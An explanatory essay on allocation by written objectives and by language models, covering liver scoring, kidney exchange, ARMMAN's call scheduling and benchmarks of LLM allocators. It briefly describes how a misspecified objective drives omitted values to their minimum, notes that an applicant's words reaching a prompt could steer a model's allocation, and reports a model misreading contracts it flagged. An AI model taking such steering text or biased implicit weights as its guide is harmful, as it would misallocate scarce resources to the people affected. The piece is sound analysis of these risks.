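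## Algorithms that allocate by a written objective

Residents of Porto Alegre could spend months debating sewers, but a British transplant centre has only 45 minutes to accept a donated liver, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). That leaves no time to debate which patient should get it. In cases like this, people write down an objective beforehand and a program applies it to everyone on the list. The program follows the objective as written, including any simplifications people made because they lacked data or time.

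### A score for donated livers

Before 2018, most livers donated in Britain went to the transplant centre whose zone the donor had died in, and doctors there chose the patient who seemed to need one most. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs British organ donation, then switched to a national ranking for most adults. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the aim is to place each liver with the patient most likely to benefit. The organisation expected the scheme to add years of life and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

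The ranking uses a transplant benefit score:

score = M2 − M1

M1 is how long the patient can expect to live over the next five years without a transplant, and M2 is how long they can expect to live over the same period with this particular liver. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. If the liver suits several patients, the one with the highest score gets the first offer.

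Statisticians estimated both models from past patients, but M1 was much harder to estimate. Doctors had usually transplanted the sickest patients first, so those who stayed on the list were healthier than average, and their records made waiting look safer than it was. NHS Blood and Transplant corrected for this by giving extra weight to people who resembled the transplanted patients but were still waiting. It could do less about the shortage of evidence on survival without a transplant in years three to five, because nearly everyone on the list had received a liver, died or left within two years.

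### How a five-year limit affects the young

Neither model counts survival after year five. In an invented example, Maya is 30 and would live 3 more years without a transplant and 35 with one. George is 65 and would live 1 more year without a transplant and 12 with one.

| Years counted | Maya's benefit | George's benefit | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 | George |
| 10 | 7 | 9 | George |
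| 20 | 17 | 11 | Maya |
| No limit | 32 | 11 | Maya |

With a five-year limit, both patients get the maximum for life after the transplant, so their ranking depends only on how long they would live without one. George ranks higher because he would die sooner. He would rank higher under any limit shorter than 14 years, although the liver would give Maya almost three times as many extra years.

The real scores show the same pattern. Researchers calculated them for 1,808 patients the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed since 2002, and compared people aged 60 or over with people aged 25 to 49. The two groups were about equally ill by the usual blood-test measures.

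| Median prediction, in days | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Transplant benefit score | 1,317 | 706 |

Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to receive an offer before they were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, while many younger patients had to become severely ill to score that high. The American system and the one serving Germany and several of its neighbours did not rank patients by age.

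A defender of the score can point out that Maya has time to wait for another liver and George doesn't. But Persad and colleagues' objection to treating the sickest first applies here too, because other people like George keep joining the list, and Maya will rank below each of them until her own health collapses. The defence also depends on M1's prediction that older people die so much sooner at the same level of illness, which is hard to trust because there is little data after year two.

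The score determines only part of the allocation. It doesn't measure suffering, so some patients whose disease causes severe suffering but isn't quickly fatal wait on a separate track. A random draw sends about a tenth of the livers to that track. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to the local centre, where doctors choose the patient. Surgeons can also decline an offer. Figures in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* imply that only a little over half of the livers on the score-ranked track went to a patient selected through the ranking.

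### Correcting the score for people with cancer

People with liver cancer did badly for a different reason. In 2021 NHS Blood and Transplant used the donors and patients of 2018–19 to simulate who would have come first for each liver under fourteen versions of the score. People with cancer made up 21 percent of the waiting list, but the version then in use put them first for only 5 percent of livers.

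The result depended heavily on a choice that would seem purely technical to whoever made it. Survival on the waiting list had varied from year to year, so the models included the year a patient joined, and the statisticians had to assign each new patient to one of the past years. With the same updated data, people with cancer ranked first for 3 percent of livers when the earliest year was used and 21 percent when the latest was used.

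The working group eventually replaced that part of M1 with survival estimates from published research, and recommended the version in the last column.

| | Waiting list | Actual transplants, 2018–19 | Original score, simulated | Recommended update, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with liver cancer | 21% | 12% | 5% | 15% |
| Adults under 50 | 31% | 28% | – | 24% |
| People aged 60 or over | 33% | 38% | – | 45% |
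| Deaths and removals for worsening health | – | 61 | 49 | 48 |
| Estimated years of life | – | – | 4,086 | 3,886 |

On the scheme's own measure, the update was slightly worse. It lost about 200 estimated years of life, or 5 percent, though it prevented one more death or removal. The group had rejected several versions because they ranked too few people with cancer first relative to their share of the list. That is a reasonable standard of fairness, but it isn't part of M2 − M1. Because people with cancer tend to be older, correcting the score for them left fewer livers for the young.

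The update took effect in October 2022. In May 2023 the scheme stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. The Chicago case showed that doctors partly control this.

It is hard to tell whether the scheme has achieved its aim. Before 2018, 10 to 11 percent of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the annual figure has ranged from 6 to 12 percent. The pandemic disrupted transplants for part of that time, and there is no comparison group.

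### The review of the liver scheme

In April 2025, while the scheme was under formal review, a group of charities asked for independent experts to check the calculation and for the results to be shared openly (PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025)). PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts and often starts in young adults.

PSC Support's *NLOS* describes the draft the review produced in September. The draft recommended that the score not use unadjusted age and that it measure need more broadly, possibly including quality of life. Patients would be able to appeal, and they and their doctors would get a tool for calculating scores.

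The charity says its members wait longer than others. In the 2018–19 data, about half of the people with this disease received one of the livers in the study, compared with 47 percent of everyone on the list. So they weren't less likely to get a liver that year, though they may have waited longer or been sicker when they got it.

The medical director for transplantation announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025) that the review was complete and that work on implementing it would begin. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* reports that statisticians were already examining what effects the recommendations would have. Their job is hard because the previous correction helped one group at the expense of another.

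### Kidney swaps and public opinion

Committees of doctors and statisticians designed the liver score. For kidneys, some researchers have tried asking the public instead.

A healthy person can give a kidney to a relative, but many donors are incompatible with the person they want to help. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors. A program searches for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and often finds several sets that produce the same number. Suppose pair 1 could swap with pair 2 or with pair 3, but not both. Either way two people get kidneys, so the program needs a way to break the tie.

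For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020), the researchers first asked people online which patient characteristics should matter, then chose three and gave each two levels. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. That makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. Nearly 300 people then said which patient in each pair should get the kidney.

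The researchers turned these answers into weights with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers patient i to patient j is

w(i) / (w(i) + w(j))

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One a month | Healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | One a month | Cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five a day | Healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | One a month | Healthy | 0.070 |
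| 30 | Five a day | Cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | One a month | Cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five a day | Healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five a day | Cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The top patient's weight is about 360 times the bottom patient's, which means the model predicts that nearly everyone would choose the first over the second. It doesn't mean anyone thinks one life is worth 360 others. Respondents never chose between one patient and several, so their answers can't supply moral weights of the kind GiveWell uses.

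A program that maximised total weight would save one healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks alcohol rather than four people of the same age and habits whose cancer is in remission, because the combined weight of the four (4 × 0.236) is less than 1. Freedman and colleagues avoided this by using the weights only to choose between sets with the same number of transplants.

In simulated exchanges, the weights made patients near the top of the table more likely to get kidneys and patients near the bottom less likely. The effect was strongest for patients who are hard to match, such as those with blood group O whose donors have another group. These patients outnumber the available swaps, so most ties are among them, and a rule that only breaks ties can determine whether some of them ever get a kidney.

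A single set of weights also hides disagreement. If 60 percent of people would put the young drinker ahead of the old abstainer, the program does so every time, and the other 40 percent have no influence on that choice. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) proposes learning how preferences vary across the population and drawing new weights from that distribution for each round of matching, so that minority views sometimes prevail. This resembles dividing a budget among moral views in proportion to one's credence in each.

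### People who change their answers

Later research casts doubt on the survey answers. In 2024 Kyle Boerstler, Vijay Keswani and colleagues asked the same people the same questions about who should get a kidney, in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10 to 18 percent of the time, and more often when they found the choice difficult or took longer over it. Few of them could have changed their moral views that often in two weeks.

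That much inconsistency wouldn't disturb the top or bottom of the table, but it could easily reverse the third and fourth rows, where the weights imply a split of about 60 to 40. A designer can average out random changes by asking more people more often. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) also trains models to predict how stable the preferences are over time, as well as what individuals and groups will choose. But if people change their minds because they are torn, the average is more precise than their actual beliefs.

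Keswani and colleagues also interviewed 20 people about how they made such choices. The participants used different methods, took shortcuts to simplify hard cases, and sometimes changed their opinions while explaining them. A model that gives each characteristic a fixed weight can't represent all of this. For example, someone might ignore drinking unless the two patients are about the same age. The fitted model would give drinking a moderate weight in every case, which is too low when the ages are close and too high when they aren't.

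Such a model may still predict most answers correctly. That accuracy is enough for a program that recommends films, but a patient who is denied a kidney because of a tie-break could fairly ask for a reason that somebody holds.

### Whom to phone this week

ARMMAN, a non-profit in India, sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. Many of the women stop listening. A phone call from a health worker can bring a woman back, but the staff can call only a small share each week. In a study in May 2022, they could make 175 calls a week for a group of 15,000, according to *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023).

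Choosing whom to call is a restless bandit problem. The word "bandit" comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler must decide which arm to pull. Here each arm is a woman, who is either engaged or not engaged. *Optimistic Whittle Index Policy* (2022) counts a woman as engaged if she listens to more than 30 seconds of a message that lasts about a minute. The problem is "restless" because women move between the two states whether or not anyone calls them.

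Finding a perfect plan would require considering every combination of the women's states. With 20 women there are more than a million combinations, and with thousands of women no computer could list them all. In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut, which is to evaluate one person at a time. The program receives a hypothetical credit, measured in weeks of listening, whenever staff leave a woman alone. With no credit, calling her is worthwhile if it helps at all, but with a large enough credit, leaving her alone is better. Her Whittle index is the credit at which calling her and leaving her alone are equally good, and each week staff call the women with the highest indices.

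Suppose two hypothetical women, Asha and Meera, have both stopped listening. Without a call, each has a 10 percent chance of listening next week. A call raises Asha's chance to 50 percent and Meera's to 70 percent, so Meera would be the better choice if only next week mattered. But once Asha is listening, she has a 90 percent chance of continuing each week without further calls, compared with 40 percent for Meera.

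Getting Asha to listen again is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …, or 5 weeks of listening, because the gap between her chance of listening and that of a woman who had stopped shrinks to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of its size each week. For Meera the factor is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, which gives about 1.4 weeks. Multiplying these totals by the effect of a call gives an index of 0.4 × 5 = 2 for Asha and 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.86 for Meera, so staff should call Asha. The index is about zero for a woman who would keep listening without a call and for one whom no call can persuade.

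Nobody knows these probabilities for a woman who has just joined. The researchers estimated them from earlier participants with similar characteristics, such as age, income and education.

### The field trial

*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports a seven-week trial that randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups of about 7,700. All the women kept getting the automated messages. In one group, staff called the women with the highest Whittle indices. In another, staff made the same number of calls but called women in the order they were listed. The third group got no such calls.

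Each week for seven weeks, the researchers counted how far the number of listeners had fallen since the start, then added up the seven figures. The total was 32 percent (622) lower in the Whittle group than in the group without calls. In the group where staff worked down the list, it was only 5 percent (101) lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same number of calls therefore reduced the total about six times as much when the women were chosen using the index, though the direct comparison between the two groups that got calls was statistically weaker.

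The difference of 622 comes to about 90 more women listening in an average week, out of 7,700. This gain is useful for a charity with very few callers, but "a 30 percent reduction" makes it sound bigger.

*Decision-Focused Evaluation* compares later rounds of the program and finds that predictions could become more accurate overall while the results got worse. Errors about a few hundred women near the cut-off change who gets a call, whereas most women rank so far below it that a more accurate forecast for them makes no difference.

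All of this measures listening, but ARMMAN exists to improve health. *Beyond Listenership* (2025) tested whether more listening leads to better health. Women in the program with AI-scheduled calls listened more, were more likely to take iron or calcium supplements after the birth, and knew more about some important health topics. This is much better evidence of a health benefit than a count of calls, but it doesn't show that the program reduced deaths.

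Even if listening improves health on average, the index may pick the wrong women. Suppose Meera is severely anaemic, and a week of messages does four times as much for her health as for Asha's. If the index counts health instead of listening, Meera's becomes 3.4 and she gets the call. The designers can make this change within the bandit method just by giving some women's weeks more weight. Somebody has to choose those weights, and researchers have begun testing whether language models can write such objectives from a plain request.

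### What happens to anything the objective omits

The liver score omits life after year five, and ARMMAN's objective omits how much each woman needs the information. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about omissions like these.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who values several things and would always like more of each, but who describes only some of them to a program. All of them draw on the same limited resources, so once those resources are fully in use, more of one thing means less of another. The program keeps changing the world to get more of what the person described. Under these assumptions, if the process settles, everything the person left out ends up at its lowest possible level.

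The person's welfare can fall without limit if it is also true, roughly, that running short of any one thing eventually does more harm than any feasible amount of the others can make up for.

A hypothetical clinic has 100 staff hours a week to divide between phone calls and home visits. The value of its work is ln(hours of calls) + ln(hours of visits), so both kinds of work matter and have diminishing returns. The objective of the program that allocates the hours includes only calls.

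| Hours of calls | Hours of visits | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

At first the program helps, because the clinic had been making too few calls. A manager who checked after 30 hours had moved to calls would find the clinic at its best and might stop checking. At 80 hours of calls the gain is gone, and after that the value falls faster and faster.

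The theorem's assumptions matter a great deal. Suppose the example fund's trustees used an algorithm to avert as many deaths as possible. Option A would get nothing, as the theorem predicts, but the households it would have helped would stay at $500 a year and wouldn't become any poorer. ARMMAN's system is safer still, because it can only decide who receives a fixed number of calls and can't take money from another program to raise its score. Where listening to the calls itself improves health, listening and health rise together, at least up to a point, which weakens the conflict that drives the theorem. The result is most worrying for a system with wide powers over resources that people also need for other things.

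Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is an objective that covers everything, even if only by requiring the program to leave anything not specifically mentioned unchanged. At the clinic, home visits would stay at 80 hours. Nothing would get worse, but the program couldn't improve the clinic, because every extra call needs an hour taken from other work.

The other remedy is to update the objective as the situation changes. Starting from 20 hours of calls, the manager sees that another hour of calls would add more than another hour of visits, so she asks for more calls. She stops at 50 hours of each, where an extra hour of either would add the same amount. If she updates the objective often enough, this process reaches the best division even though no single objective was complete. But if the program moves 40 hours between reviews, it goes from 20 hours of calls to 60.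 She then asks for more visits, the program moves 40 hours back, and the clinic keeps switching between 20 and 60 hours of calls without settling at 50. The manager must also be able to tell which kind of work is falling short, including kinds that nobody thought to write down.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the theorem with other proposals to limit how hard a system optimises. In 2016 Jessica Taylor suggested choosing at random from, for example, the best 10 percent of ordinary actions instead of taking the best one, which makes an extreme choice less likely. In 2023 Jacek Karwowski and colleagues worked out when to stop optimising an imperfect objective, given a limit on how far it might be from the true one. At the clinic, stopping anywhere between 20 and 80 hours of calls leaves things better than at the start. Both methods lose some benefit if the original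 objective was right.

Britain's liver scheme has relied on periodic correction. The first update to the estimates came four and a half years after the scheme began, and PSC Support complains that other changes advisers had agreed on had still not been made after more than five. About 1,000 people join the list for a planned transplant each year, and most of them get a liver, die or leave the list within two years, so corrections this slow come too late for them.

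## When a language model is asked to allocate

A language model can draft a new objective in seconds, which could make corrections much faster than they were in Britain's liver scheme. A model can also choose the recipients itself, without a written objective. That is riskier, because people can read and test a written objective before using it.

### From a request to an objective

ARMMAN, the Indian charity that chooses which mothers to phone, sometimes wants to give priority to a particular group, for example when it starts work in a new region. Its existing program values every woman's listening equally. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, tested a system that would let staff change this by typing a request in English. It works in four steps:

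1. A member of staff types a goal, such as "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution."
2. A language model (Google's Gemini Pro) receives the goal and a list of the facts the charity records about each woman, such as her age, her income and who owns the phone. It writes a line of code that sets how much a week of listening by each woman is worth.
3. A second program works out whom to call under that objective and simulates the results.
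4. The language model sees how much of the listening came from each age, income and education group, and picks the candidate objective that fits the goal best. That objective goes into the next request as an example, and the cycle repeats.

In one run, two candidate objectives gave the oldest women 28 and 32 percent of the listening, and the model picked the one that gave them 32.

The researchers tried 16 goals on simulated women, using records of 7,668 real participants. They wrote their own objective for each goal and treated it as the correct answer. A score of 0 means the system did no better than calling women at random, and 1 means it did as well as the researchers' objective.

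| Goal: give some priority to | Charity's existing objective | Model's first draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older women | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Women with little education | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Women who prefer evening calls and registered through a non-profit | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Women who may be hard to reach by phone | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Average of all 16 goals | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

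These scores are only as reliable as the researchers' answers. For the first goal, their objective valued a week of listening at 2.1 for a woman in the oldest group and 0.1 for anyone else, so "slightly" meant 21 times as much. In one published example, the model's revised objective used 1.2 and 1, which is much closer to what most people mean by "slightly".

The difference can change who gets a call. Suppose that Meera, from the earlier example, is in the oldest group and Asha isn't. When every woman's listening counted equally, Meera's index was 0.86 and Asha's was 2. With the researchers' weights, Meera's index is 1.8 and Asha's is 0.2, so staff would call Meera. With the model's weights, Meera's is 1.03 and Asha's is still 2, so staff would call Asha.

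The test was also easier than it looks, because the sample prompt that Behari and colleagues published contains a worked example with weights of 0.1 and 2, the same numbers they used in their own objectives.

To prioritise women who may be hard to reach, the researchers' objective favoured those whose husband or family owned the phone. The system scored 0.92, even though on average only about 6 percent of the facts in the model's revised objectives matched the researchers' choices. The model may have found other facts that tend to go with not owning a phone, so a high score doesn't show that a program favours women for the reason staff had in mind.

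The example fund's trustees would face the same problem if they asked a model to "slightly favour people alive today". Suppose again that option C saves only people who aren't born yet. A weight of 1.2 would raise B's score from 20 to 24, still far below C's 100, but a weight of 21 would raise B's score to 420. The trustees could at least see the weight in the code and correct it.

ARMMAN did not use the system to choose whom to call. Behari and colleagues say the system would first need field trials and tests in Indian languages, and that health experts should monitor which groups benefit.

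### Two requests at once

If staff ask to prioritise both older women and women with little education, an objective that helps one group more may help the other less. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) found that the earlier system handled such requests unpredictably. It sometimes strongly favoured one group, and sometimes picked an objective when another candidate would have been better for both.

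Their alternative, the Social Choice Language Model, takes the final choice away from the language model. The language model writes 20 candidate objectives, and a separate program scores each one on how well it meets each request. The program then combines the scores with a formula the user has picked. The three main formulas maximise the sum of the scores, their product or the lowest score. In this invented example, the scores are percentage gains in listening.

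| Candidate | Older women | Women with little education | Sum | Product | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 14 | 1 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| Y | 9 | 4 | 13 | 36 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

The sum picks X, the product picks Y and the lower score picks Z. All three are versions of one formula for n scores,

((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1, this is the ordinary average, which ranks candidates in the same order as the sum. As p approaches zero, it ranks them by the product of their scores, and as p approaches negative infinity, it ranks them by their lowest score.

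Verma and colleagues call these social welfare functions, but the functions combine scores for how well an objective meets each request, not the welfare of each woman. A request about 50 women counts as much as one about 1,000 unless the user adds weights. Maximising the lowest score favours the request that is met least well, which may not be the one about the worst-off women.

The scores can come from simulations or from a language model that rates each candidate on a scale of 1 to 5. Simulations worked better in the tests. Even if every score is off by up to about 10 percent, the chosen candidate is at most 19 percent worse (1 − 0.9² = 0.19) than the best one by the user's formula.

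The researchers tested 12 pairs of requests on simulated groups of 2,100 women, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. With simulated scores, the new system beat the old one on both the total gain and the smaller gain, whichever formula it used.

They also asked both systems to leave the distribution of benefits across other characteristics unchanged. Without this request, the favoured groups gained a total of 6.8 percent under the old system and 13.1 percent under the new one. The request eliminated the old system's gain and barely reduced its side effects. Under the new system, the gain rose to 15.4 percent and the side effects fell by about two thirds.

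This is good evidence for making the trade-off with an explicit formula, at least with the Gemini model available in 2024. A newer model might follow several instructions at once more reliably, but staff would still not know how it had weighed them. The sizes of the gains are less informative, because the researchers invented the effects of a call. Too few women had received calls to estimate those effects reliably.

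### Models that hand out work

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had 20 language models allocate work directly. Each model played the mayor of a small town with 12 workers, all smaller language models. The test had 63 sequences of 50 questions, and the mayor chose a worker for each question. Workers earned a commission for every task, even those they got wrong, and the mayor could give a failed task to another worker. The prompt told mayors to allocate work "fairly and efficiently".

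The score was

(1 − Gini) × return

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 if every worker gets the same number of tasks, and close to 1 if one worker gets nearly all of them. The return is the number of correct answers per unit of computing cost. The researchers also tried some simple rules that need no language model.

| Who or what allocates | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
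| Rule: pick the worker with the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: pick among the workers with the best returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the best model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, the worst model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Random choice beat 15 of the 20 models, and two simple rules beat all 20. Models that people rated highly in conversation often did badly. All 20 models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones, but these results give little reason to assume that a stronger model would allocate better.

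The results don't fit well with Shi and colleagues' conclusion that most of the models have a strong "utilitarian" preference, meaning that they put productivity ahead of equality. A mayor who cared only about productivity could have followed the simple rule and earned a return of 122, but the models earned between 35 and 69. GPT-5 scored about half as high on equality as random choice, and its return was only 31 percent higher.

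When the researchers made models explain their choices more briefly, equality usually fell, which they interpret as a shift towards utilitarianism. But for Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS, both equality and productivity fell, with its return dropping from 69 to 47.

Utilitarians also add up welfare, not output. The benchmark measures workers' welfare by the tasks they receive, because each task brings a commission. A utilitarian mayor would therefore want to hand out as many paid tasks as possible, and could do so by picking workers who were likely to fail, since someone else would then be paid to try again. The return instead measures how cheaply the town gets correct answers.

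A simpler explanation is that many models were bad at spotting good workers. At the start, the mayor saw each worker's results on standard tests. According to the prompt, the mayor would also see information on costs, but the table in the published sample has none, so mayors had to learn the costs as they went. Several highly rated models kept relying on the test results. Grok 4's allocation correlated 0.88 with those results but only 0.26 with the returns the workers produced.

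The number of tasks a person gets is also a poor measure of their welfare. A first job usually matters more to someone than a fifth, and a person in debt may need the work more than a neighbour with savings. The workers in the benchmark had no needs, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would favour someone worse off.

The models were easy to influence. Adding a sentence to the prompt that threatened to punish inequality raised equality by 0.08 on average and lowered the return by about 6 points. The equality of Claude Sonnet 4's allocations rose from 0.48 to 0.70. A designer could use such a sentence to steer a model, and so could an applicant whose words ended up in the prompt.

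### Who gets the kidney

Two studies of kidney allocation seem to contradict each other. In one, language models almost never left the choice to chance, and in the other they usually did.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, questions that earlier researchers had put to people. In one set, two patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. People chose the less popular patient 17 percent of the time, while the models in the published comparison did so between 0.2 and 6 percent of the time. When given the option of flipping a coin, the models used it far less than people did.

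The models also ranked the eight kinds of patient from the earlier kidney survey. People had generally put youth first, but many models put lighter drinking first. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, and two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient.

Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing one model with hundreds of people, even though one person's answers to repeated questions would not vary much either, because a hospital might consult the same model about every patient. If that model always gave the majority's answer, the minority's view would have no influence, as happens when a kidney exchange uses a single set of weights.

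Training on human decisions helped, but only partly. The researchers took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained the model Qwen-3-14B on the first 30 and had it predict the rest. Its accuracy rose from 58 to 77 percent, about the same as a decision tree, a far simpler kind of program. Trained models also began to flip coins, but they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped one.

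*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, August 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Seven of them ran both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 configurations. In these tests, the two patients were identical except that patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs, which can contribute to kidney failure. Patient B had since stopped, and the doctor expected both to do equally well after a transplant.

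In a closely related set of cases, models and people rated patient B almost equally responsible for the behaviour, with averages of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But 68 percent of people gave the kidney to patient A, while the models decided randomly 83 percent of the time. The models also rated deciding on the basis of the behaviour as more unfair, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with people's 3.9.

The format of the conversation explains some of the difference between the two studies. When Hosseini and colleagues asked each question separately, without showing the models earlier questions or answers, random choices fell from 83 to 64 percent. The wording of the random option doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers changed "decide randomly" to "flip a coin" for five of the models, those models still chose it 74 percent of the time.

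Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to the patients. Dickerson's patients differed in ways that many people consider legitimate reasons to prefer one of them, such as age and health, whereas the new patients differed only in blame. This can't fully explain the difference, because some of Dickerson's pairs differed only in how much they drank, and the models still tended to choose the lighter drinker.

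The doctor's forecast may be what matters. A model can treat heavy drinking as a sign that the transplant is less likely to succeed, but once the forecast is given, drinking is relevant only to blame. A further test, in which Hosseini and colleagues described hip operations where smoking raised the risk of infection, offers some support for this idea. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the operation to the non-smoker 85 percent of the time, although it had chosen randomly in every kidney and lung cancer case. But most models changed much less, and the overall difference could be due to chance.

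Only Llama 3.3 appears in both studies, so newer training methods could also explain part of the shift. Running the newer models on Dickerson's pairs would help separate these explanations.

Choosing at random is a defensible answer to the newer cases, because both patients would benefit equally and many ethicists think that past behaviour shouldn't affect treatment. But a doctor who has seen the model agree that patient B is responsible might wrongly expect it to recommend patient A.

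Whether a patient could easily have known the risk also affected the models' ratings more than people's. When patient B had no easy way of knowing it, the models' rating of B's responsibility for the kidney failure fell from 5.1 to 2.1 out of 7. People's average ratings differed by only about 0.4 between the versions of the story.

### Judging one's own share

A model that divides an inheritance or settles a dispute needs some standard of fairness. Two common ones are:

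- Envy-freeness: nobody would prefer someone else's share to their own.
- Proportionality: when n people divide something, each gets at least 1/n of the total value, by their own valuation.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, September 2026) compared the fairness standards that models and people apply. Each model played one of four pirates dividing ten objects. In one case, the pirate valued the whole treasure at $236 and received a trophy and a jacket worth $73. This share is proportional because it exceeds $59, a quarter of the total. But if another pirate got the diamond, the stone bust and the treasure map, which the first pirate valued at $89, the division would not be envy-free.

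Models were more likely than people to call envy-free divisions fair, and their approval dropped sharply for divisions that met only weaker standards. This strictness could be a problem in practice. If two people inherit only a painting and both want it, giving it to either one leaves the other envious.

The models were also much more likely than people to agree to swaps that benefited both pirates. But they almost never accepted a swap that made them worse off but helped another pirate, while some people did.

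The models in the main comparison matched individual people's answers 55 to 67 percent of the time. OpenAI's recent GPT-5.6-Terra matched 61 percent, less than Phi-4-14B, a much smaller model. Training two models on people's answers mainly taught them to give the most common answer.

These results are less relevant to an allocator than the kidney studies are, because each model was judging its own share. A person can accept less for themselves and still insist on strict equality between two strangers, so the test doesn't show how a model would divide things between other people.

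### Exchange rates between lives

GiveWell publishes the moral weights it uses, but a language model's weights can only be estimated from its choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, over many pairs. Some outcomes involved different numbers of people from particular groups. For each group, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

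U(N) = a · ln N + b

Here U is the value the model seems to place on saving N people from a group, and a and b are numbers estimated for that group. Suppose a is 1 for two groups, and b is 0 for one and 2.3 for the other. Saving one person from the group with the higher b is worth as much as saving ten from the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist's life.

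That rate is inferred from a curve fitted to GPT-4o's choices, not taken from any answer the model gave. The curve fits those choices closely but would make a strange moral rule. Because it is logarithmic, saving 2,000 people instead of 1,000 adds no more value than saving two instead of one. An allocator who took the curve literally would soon give little weight to saving more children under option B.

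Mazeika and colleagues repeated the exercise with different languages, phrasings and labels, and the results were strongly correlated, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be noise. But the correlation covers all the outcomes together, so it could stay high even if the small differences between religions changed.

In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell raised the more serious objection that the questions forced the model to pick a side. When they let it answer that it was indifferent between lives in different countries, it usually did. A person forced to choose between two strangers will also name one, which doesn't prove they value the other less. The implied rates could still matter if a program forces the same kind of choice, for example by making the model rank every applicant with no ties.

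*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) puts such estimates on a firmer mathematical footing. Before a model answers with a single symbol, such as A or B, it computes a score for each. In standard sampling, the chance of A is

e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores 2 and the other option scores 1, the model answers A about 73 percent of the time. Economists use the formula behind this figure to infer people's preferences from their choices, and it matches the Bradley–Terry model from the kidney survey if each weight is e raised to the score. Researchers can therefore treat the scores as a measure of what the model prefers.

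But the formula describes any model that answers this way, including one with no consistent values. If swapping the labels A and B changes the answer, the scores partly measure a preference for a letter. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* therefore distinguishes whether a model is consistent about money and risk from whether irrelevant details change its answers. It warns that letting a model allocate resources also gives authority to the preferences behind its choices.

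### From invented cases to real files

Invented cases let researchers change one detail at a time. Using such cases, Hosseini and colleagues found that earlier questions in a conversation made random allocation more common, and Shi and colleagues found that a threat changed who got work. These results are a good reason not to rely on a model's first answer. But the researchers supply the relevant facts in a few sentences, while a real allocator has to find them.

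In 2025 an engineer working for the Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump had created to cut federal spending, used a language model to look for contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and reported that the model read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and marked more than 2,000 for possible cancellation. The model also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

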